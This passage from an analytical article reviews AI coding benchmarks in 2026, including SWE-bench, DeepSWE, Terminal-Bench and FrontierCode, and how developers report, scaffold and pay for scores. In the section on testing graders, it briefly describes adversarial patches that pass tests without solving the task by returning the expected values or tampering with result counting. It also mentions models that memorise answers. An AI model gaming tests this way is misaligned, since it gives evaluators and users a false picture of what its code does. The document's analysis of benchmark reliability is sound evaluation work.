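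The more serious worry about a developer judging benchmarks is that it chooses which ones to examine. OpenAI has published audits of two benchmarks, and Anthropic's models led both when the audits came out. OpenAI's model led a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in April. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 31% of its tasks, about the same share that OpenAI called broken in Pro.

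## What do developers report about coding ability now?

In their launches since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have emphasized newer coding tests, mainly Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and DeepSWE. Anthropic still publishes SWE-bench scores, but no longer as headline results. The leading models often score close together on the newer tests, and their order depends on the test. New versions of these tests appear every few months, so progress is harder to follow than it was when every developer reported SWE-bench Verified.

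### Who still reports SWE-bench?

OpenAI apparently published a SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it launched the day after withdrawing its recommendation of the test. Morph lists the score, 64.6%, as developer-reported. OpenAI dropped the test for its next flagship. None of the six rows in the coding table of *GPT-6 Astra* is a SWE-bench test.

Anthropic seems to have done the opposite, since Morph lists a developer-reported Pro score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic has also made SWE-bench less prominent. The text of its July launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, doesn't mention the benchmark, and the model's system card covers Verified, Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal together in less than a page. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) names three coding tests from the Opus 5.5 launch, none of which is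 SWE-bench.

| Launch | Coding tests featured | SWE-bench scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | Frontier-Bench v0.1, CursorBench 3.2 | Four SWE-bench tests, in the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, two sets of FrontierCode 1.1, an internal test of database migrations, Artificial Analysis's coding agent index | None in the coding table |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1 Main, CursorBench 4.0 | Pro, 89.9% according to Morph |

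Frontier-Bench is a 74-task successor to an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and CursorBench comes from Cursor, the maker of the code editor.

The two companies therefore differ less than the 89.9% suggests. One advantage of Anthropic's approach is that readers can still compare a new Claude model with those of 2025 on the same test, although some of the tasks are faulty and some models have copied the answers.

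### DeepSWE

Datacurve, the start-up that audited Pro in May, owns DeepSWE, a test with 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages. Its task descriptions average 2,158 characters, against 4,614 for Pro, according to Machine Herald (2026). Its solutions contain about 5.5 times as much code as Pro's. DeepSWE therefore leaves more of the design to the model than Pro, which provides requirements lists and interface notes. Datacurve has published the tasks, so DeepSWE has no more protection from future contamination than Pro's public split.

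The first DeepSWE results separated models that had scored about the same on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 both have a developer-reported score of 58.6% on Pro, but they scored 70% and 24% on DeepSWE. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which were less than five points behind them on Pro, scored 10% and 8%. Scaffold differences could explain some of this, because each developer reported its own Pro score and Datacurve cautions that its scores don't measure the model alone. But the 46-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 is larger than any scaffold effect that CAIS or Scale AI found on Pro.

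Datacurve's margins of error need some care. It gives GPT-5.5's score as 70% ± 4%, and the standard error for 113 tasks at that score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 113) ≈ 0.043

The published margins for the other models also match one standard error almost exactly. A 95% confidence interval would be about twice as wide, or roughly 8 points either way for GPT-5.5.

By the launch of GPT-6 Astra, most of the gap between the top models had closed. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, and four of them are within 1.4 points of each other, a difference of less than two tasks. The leading models were similarly close on SWE-bench Verified in February, when they had all reached about 80%.

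DeepSWE could also have a ceiling below 100%. *TestJack* classed 29 of the 113 task descriptions as underspecified, and if no model could pass those tasks, the highest fair score would be 74.3%, almost exactly where the leaders are. This is probably a coincidence, because an underspecified description does not necessarily make a task impossible. Vellum also cites a score of 75.4% reported by Meta, slightly above that limit. The tasks the leaders fail may just be hard, but somebody would have to inspect those failures to find out.

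### Terminal-Bench

Researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Laude Institute created Terminal-Bench in 2025. Agents complete its tasks using a command line, and the tasks don't have to come from a project's past commits.

One task from version 4.0 uses NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The agent has to write a faster replacement for the part that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The grader first compares the replacement's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of network. It then times both programs on pairs of random networks with 300 nodes, and the replacement must be at least 5,000 times faster on average.

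This kind of grading avoids the fault in Verified's pylint task, where the tests needed a function whose name the task didn't state. The NetworkX task specifies the package's name and how the grader will use it, and leaves the rest of the code to the agent. But such detailed instructions have the same drawback as Pro's interface notes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which quotes the task as an example, objects that the instructions specify everything and leave the agent nothing to infer.

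Terminal-Bench has had faulty tasks too, as Buchanan and colleagues found in version 2.0.

OpenAI's table gives version 4.0 scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) then reported 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model whose predecessor, Sonnet 5, had scored 10.3%.

Sonnet 5.5's Terminal-Bench score doesn't show that it is a better programmer than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at "well-scoped everyday tasks" and recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement. If Cognition is right that Terminal-Bench specifies its tasks fully, the test suits a model like Sonnet 5.5 particularly well. The two models' scores also come from different companies, which may have used different scaffolds.

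### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. METR had asked maintainers that question directly in March. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that Verified and Pro belong to a first generation of tests designed for weaker models.

The first version had three sets of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 led on all of them. It scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond, the hardest. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond but used as little as a quarter of the tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

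For FrontierCode 2.0, released on 27 October, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They wrote the grading criteria too, and marked some as "blocking". A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The overall score is therefore not a pass rate, so 45% does not mean that a maintainer would merge 45% of the patches.

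Some of the criteria cover what Cognition calls thoroughness. For instance, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a closely related part. A thorough engineer would look for it there and fix both.

OpenAI had counted unstated requirements as a fault in Verified and Pro, but FrontierCode includes them on purpose. Testing an unstated requirement is fair if a competent engineer could work it out. Nobody could have inferred the extra bug reports behind the tests in Verified's SymPy task, but an engineer could find the second copy of a bug by reading the code. In many other cases, it is harder to say whether an engineer could have worked out the requirement.

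FrontierCode leaves these decisions to the maintainers, who know their projects best. METR's study found that maintainers judge inconsistently, but written criteria at least apply the same standard to every model, even if another maintainer would have chosen a different one.

In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the maintainers' reference solution differs from the pull request that their project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says that its reviews often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, and one automated audit found a security flaw in it. Memorising the merged code should also help a model less, because that code may fail the criteria.

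| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

These models' scores span 28 points on version 2.0, compared with 11 on version 1.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost about 10 points each, and the others lost between 19 and 27. Cognition has a commercial interest in its own benchmark, but its model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth on the new version.

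### How a benchmark can test its grader

Pigott's ExpertCrowd-SWE checks most directly for the faults that auditors found in Verified and Pro. For nearly half of its tasks, the grader has to correctly classify a set of valid alternative, lazy and adversarial patches.

Each kind of patch tests for a different fault. A valid alternative patch shows whether the grader rejects correct work. For the pylint task, someone could have taken the human fix, renamed the `get_annotation` function and rerun the tests. The tests would have failed on working code, revealing the fault before any model attempted the task.

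A lazy patch can reveal the reverse problem, tests that check too little. In Pro's NodeBB task, for example, the tests would have been too weak if they had accepted a patch that still required an email address.

Adversarial patches go further, because their writers are trying to pass the tests without solving the task. For example, a patch might return the exact values the tests expect or interfere with the program that counts the results. SWE-bench has no equivalent check. It ran its tests on the old code and the human fix, which showed only that the tests could tell those two apart.

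The reference solution passed Pro's Navidrome task despite the task's error, but a trial patch written from the description alone would have failed and exposed the error.

A grader that classifies six patches correctly can still misjudge a solution that the task's author did not expect, and strong models often find such solutions. Writing the patches also takes expert time, which may be why more than half of the tasks don't have them.

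### Artificial Analysis and the choice of test

In June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. Its general Intelligence Index measures coding with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists the ten tests in version 4.3.2 of that index, which include neither Pro nor DeepSWE.

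Switching tests can matter a great deal to a particular company. The next table compares Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on eight measures, including Senior SWE-bench, a newer test from the data company Snorkel AI.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Leader | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 64.6% | Fable 5 by 15.4 | Developers, collected by Morph |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 44.5% | 37.3% | Fable 5 by 7.2 | OpenAI |
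| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.5% | 47.5% | Fable 5 by 6.0 | OpenAI |
| Senior SWE-bench | 29.1% | 24.4% | Fable 5 by 4.7 | Snorkel AI |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.9% | 60.6% | Fable 5 by 4.3 | OpenAI |
| Coding agent index v1.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 | Fable 5 by 2.1 | OpenAI, from Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | 96.2% | Sol by 1.2 | Vals AI |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 69.9% | 72.7% | Sol by 2.8 | OpenAI |

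Fable 5 is ahead on six of the eight measures, so it is probably better at programming overall. Sol leads on DeepSWE by only about three tasks, which could easily be chance. Fable 5's lead on Pro is more than twice as large as its lead on any other measure, and far too large to be chance. It could come from differences in the companies' scaffolds, from copying or memorisation, or from a real advantage on that kind of task.

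The gap between other pairs of models varies even more. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 3.8 Flash by 36.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 7.3 on both sets of FrontierCode, but trails it by 6.4 on DeepSWE. OpenAI made neither model, so it had no obvious reason to favour either. A customer might judge the two about equally good or far apart, depending on which benchmark they looked at.

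### More tests in each launch

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Its six rows of coding results give partial support:

- Astra leads the other models on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and the internal test of database migrations.
- Fable 5 is slightly ahead on both sets of FrontierCode, by 0.4 points on Extended and 0.2 on Main.
- Opus 5 leads the coding agent index by 1.1 points.

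A launch that includes results the model didn't win is better than one with a single favourable number, because readers can see that the top models are nearly level on most tests.

Astra's largest lead over the best competitor is on OpenAI's internal test, where it scored 63.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%. OpenAI ran two Claude models on that test for comparison, but only OpenAI can check the tasks or the grading. OpenAI gives no score on that test for Opus 5, which came within a point of Astra on DeepSWE and both sets of FrontierCode.

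Launch posts also describe finished jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions a tester who migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have done. Such jobs are much closer to real work than a 10-line bug fix, but the posts don't report how many similar jobs failed or whether another model could have done the same one. In one Anthropic example that does include a count, Opus 5.5 was asked to cut loading times across every page of a web app and succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved.

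The owners of the new tests are often also the developers' customers or partners. Cognition runs FrontierCode, and OpenAI's launch post quotes it as integrating Astra into Devin. Anthropic's post on Opus 5 includes praise from the companies behind Devin and Cursor, which cite results from FrontierCode and CursorBench. These companies have more at stake than the academics who built SWE-bench did, though this doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

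### What developers disclose about their runs

Some developers now explain in their launch posts how they got their scores. In a footnote to the Opus 5 post, Anthropic says that it ran Frontier-Bench in mini-SWE-agent, averaged five attempts per task, and switched to Opus 4.8 whenever a safety filter blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5. The published score for each of those two models is therefore a combined score with Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 may have handled very few tasks. Artificial Analysis labels its entry for Opus 5.5 "with fallback" for the same reason.

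OpenAI discloses that on FrontierCode it gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unrelated changes. The instructions end with "The goal is clean, mergeable code," which is very close to what FrontierCode grades. OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the test and that they resemble those in Codex, so customers would get a similar benefit. Still, Astra is within half a point of Fable 5 on both sets, and a paragraph of instructions raised Opus 4.6's score on Verified by 0.6 points.

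The rows for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE have no such note, and OpenAI doesn't name the scaffold for either. It says each score is the highest a model achieved at any effort setting. This is reasonable if the settings differ in quality, but taking the best of several runs also makes a lucky score more likely to be reported.

Published figures can also change. Vellum's copy of the launch table lists Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while OpenAI's page now lists it at 44.5%. The scores for Astra and Opus 5 also differ between the two versions, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. OpenAI probably updated the table, though Vellum could have copied it incorrectly.

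### Cost

Developers and evaluators now often publish the cost of a score alongside the score. Anthropic's main claim for Opus 5 on CursorBench was that it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best result at half the cost per task. Franzen sees this as part of a wider shift in which companies compete on how much useful work a customer gets per dollar.

A higher effort setting costs more and does not always improve results. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode at the second-highest setting, at $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at the highest, at $44.70 per task. The difference in scores may be due to chance, but the highest setting cost about three times as much for no visible gain.

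Token counts show a similar trade-off between models. On Senior SWE-bench, Fable 5 wrote an average of about 290,000 tokens per task and solved 4.7 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote about 31,000. Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5's score with a third of the tokens. Each AI company charges a different amount per token, so these counts are not prices, but they explain why a company may not choose the model that ranks first on a test.

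Testing is expensive for evaluators as well. Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 to run Opus 5.5 through its Intelligence Index once. Costs like this may discourage smaller groups from checking developers' claims.

### New versions every few months

Developers reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for 18 months without a change to its 500 tasks. The newer tests have changed much sooner. OpenAI used Terminal-Bench 2.0 for GPT-5.5 in April and version 4.0 for GPT-6 Astra. CursorBench went from version 3.2 to 4.0 between Anthropic's launches in July and September, and Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 in October.

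Frequent updates let a benchmark's owners repair faulty tasks and keep ahead of saturation and contamination, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0, which does not mean that OpenAI's models got worse. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 63.1 on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index and the newer Opus 5.5 a 58 on version 4.3.2, where it ranked first. Measuring progress across versions requires running old models on the new test, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic did for Sonnet 5.

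Anthropic's safety assessments depend less on these scores. The Opus 5 system card reports coding benchmarks in a general chapter on capabilities. In a separate chapter on risk, Anthropic assesses whether the model could automate AI research, using tests on research tasks and internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's work. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes that the model is still far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that its measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Faulty hidden tests don't affect those internal measures, but outsiders can't reproduce them.
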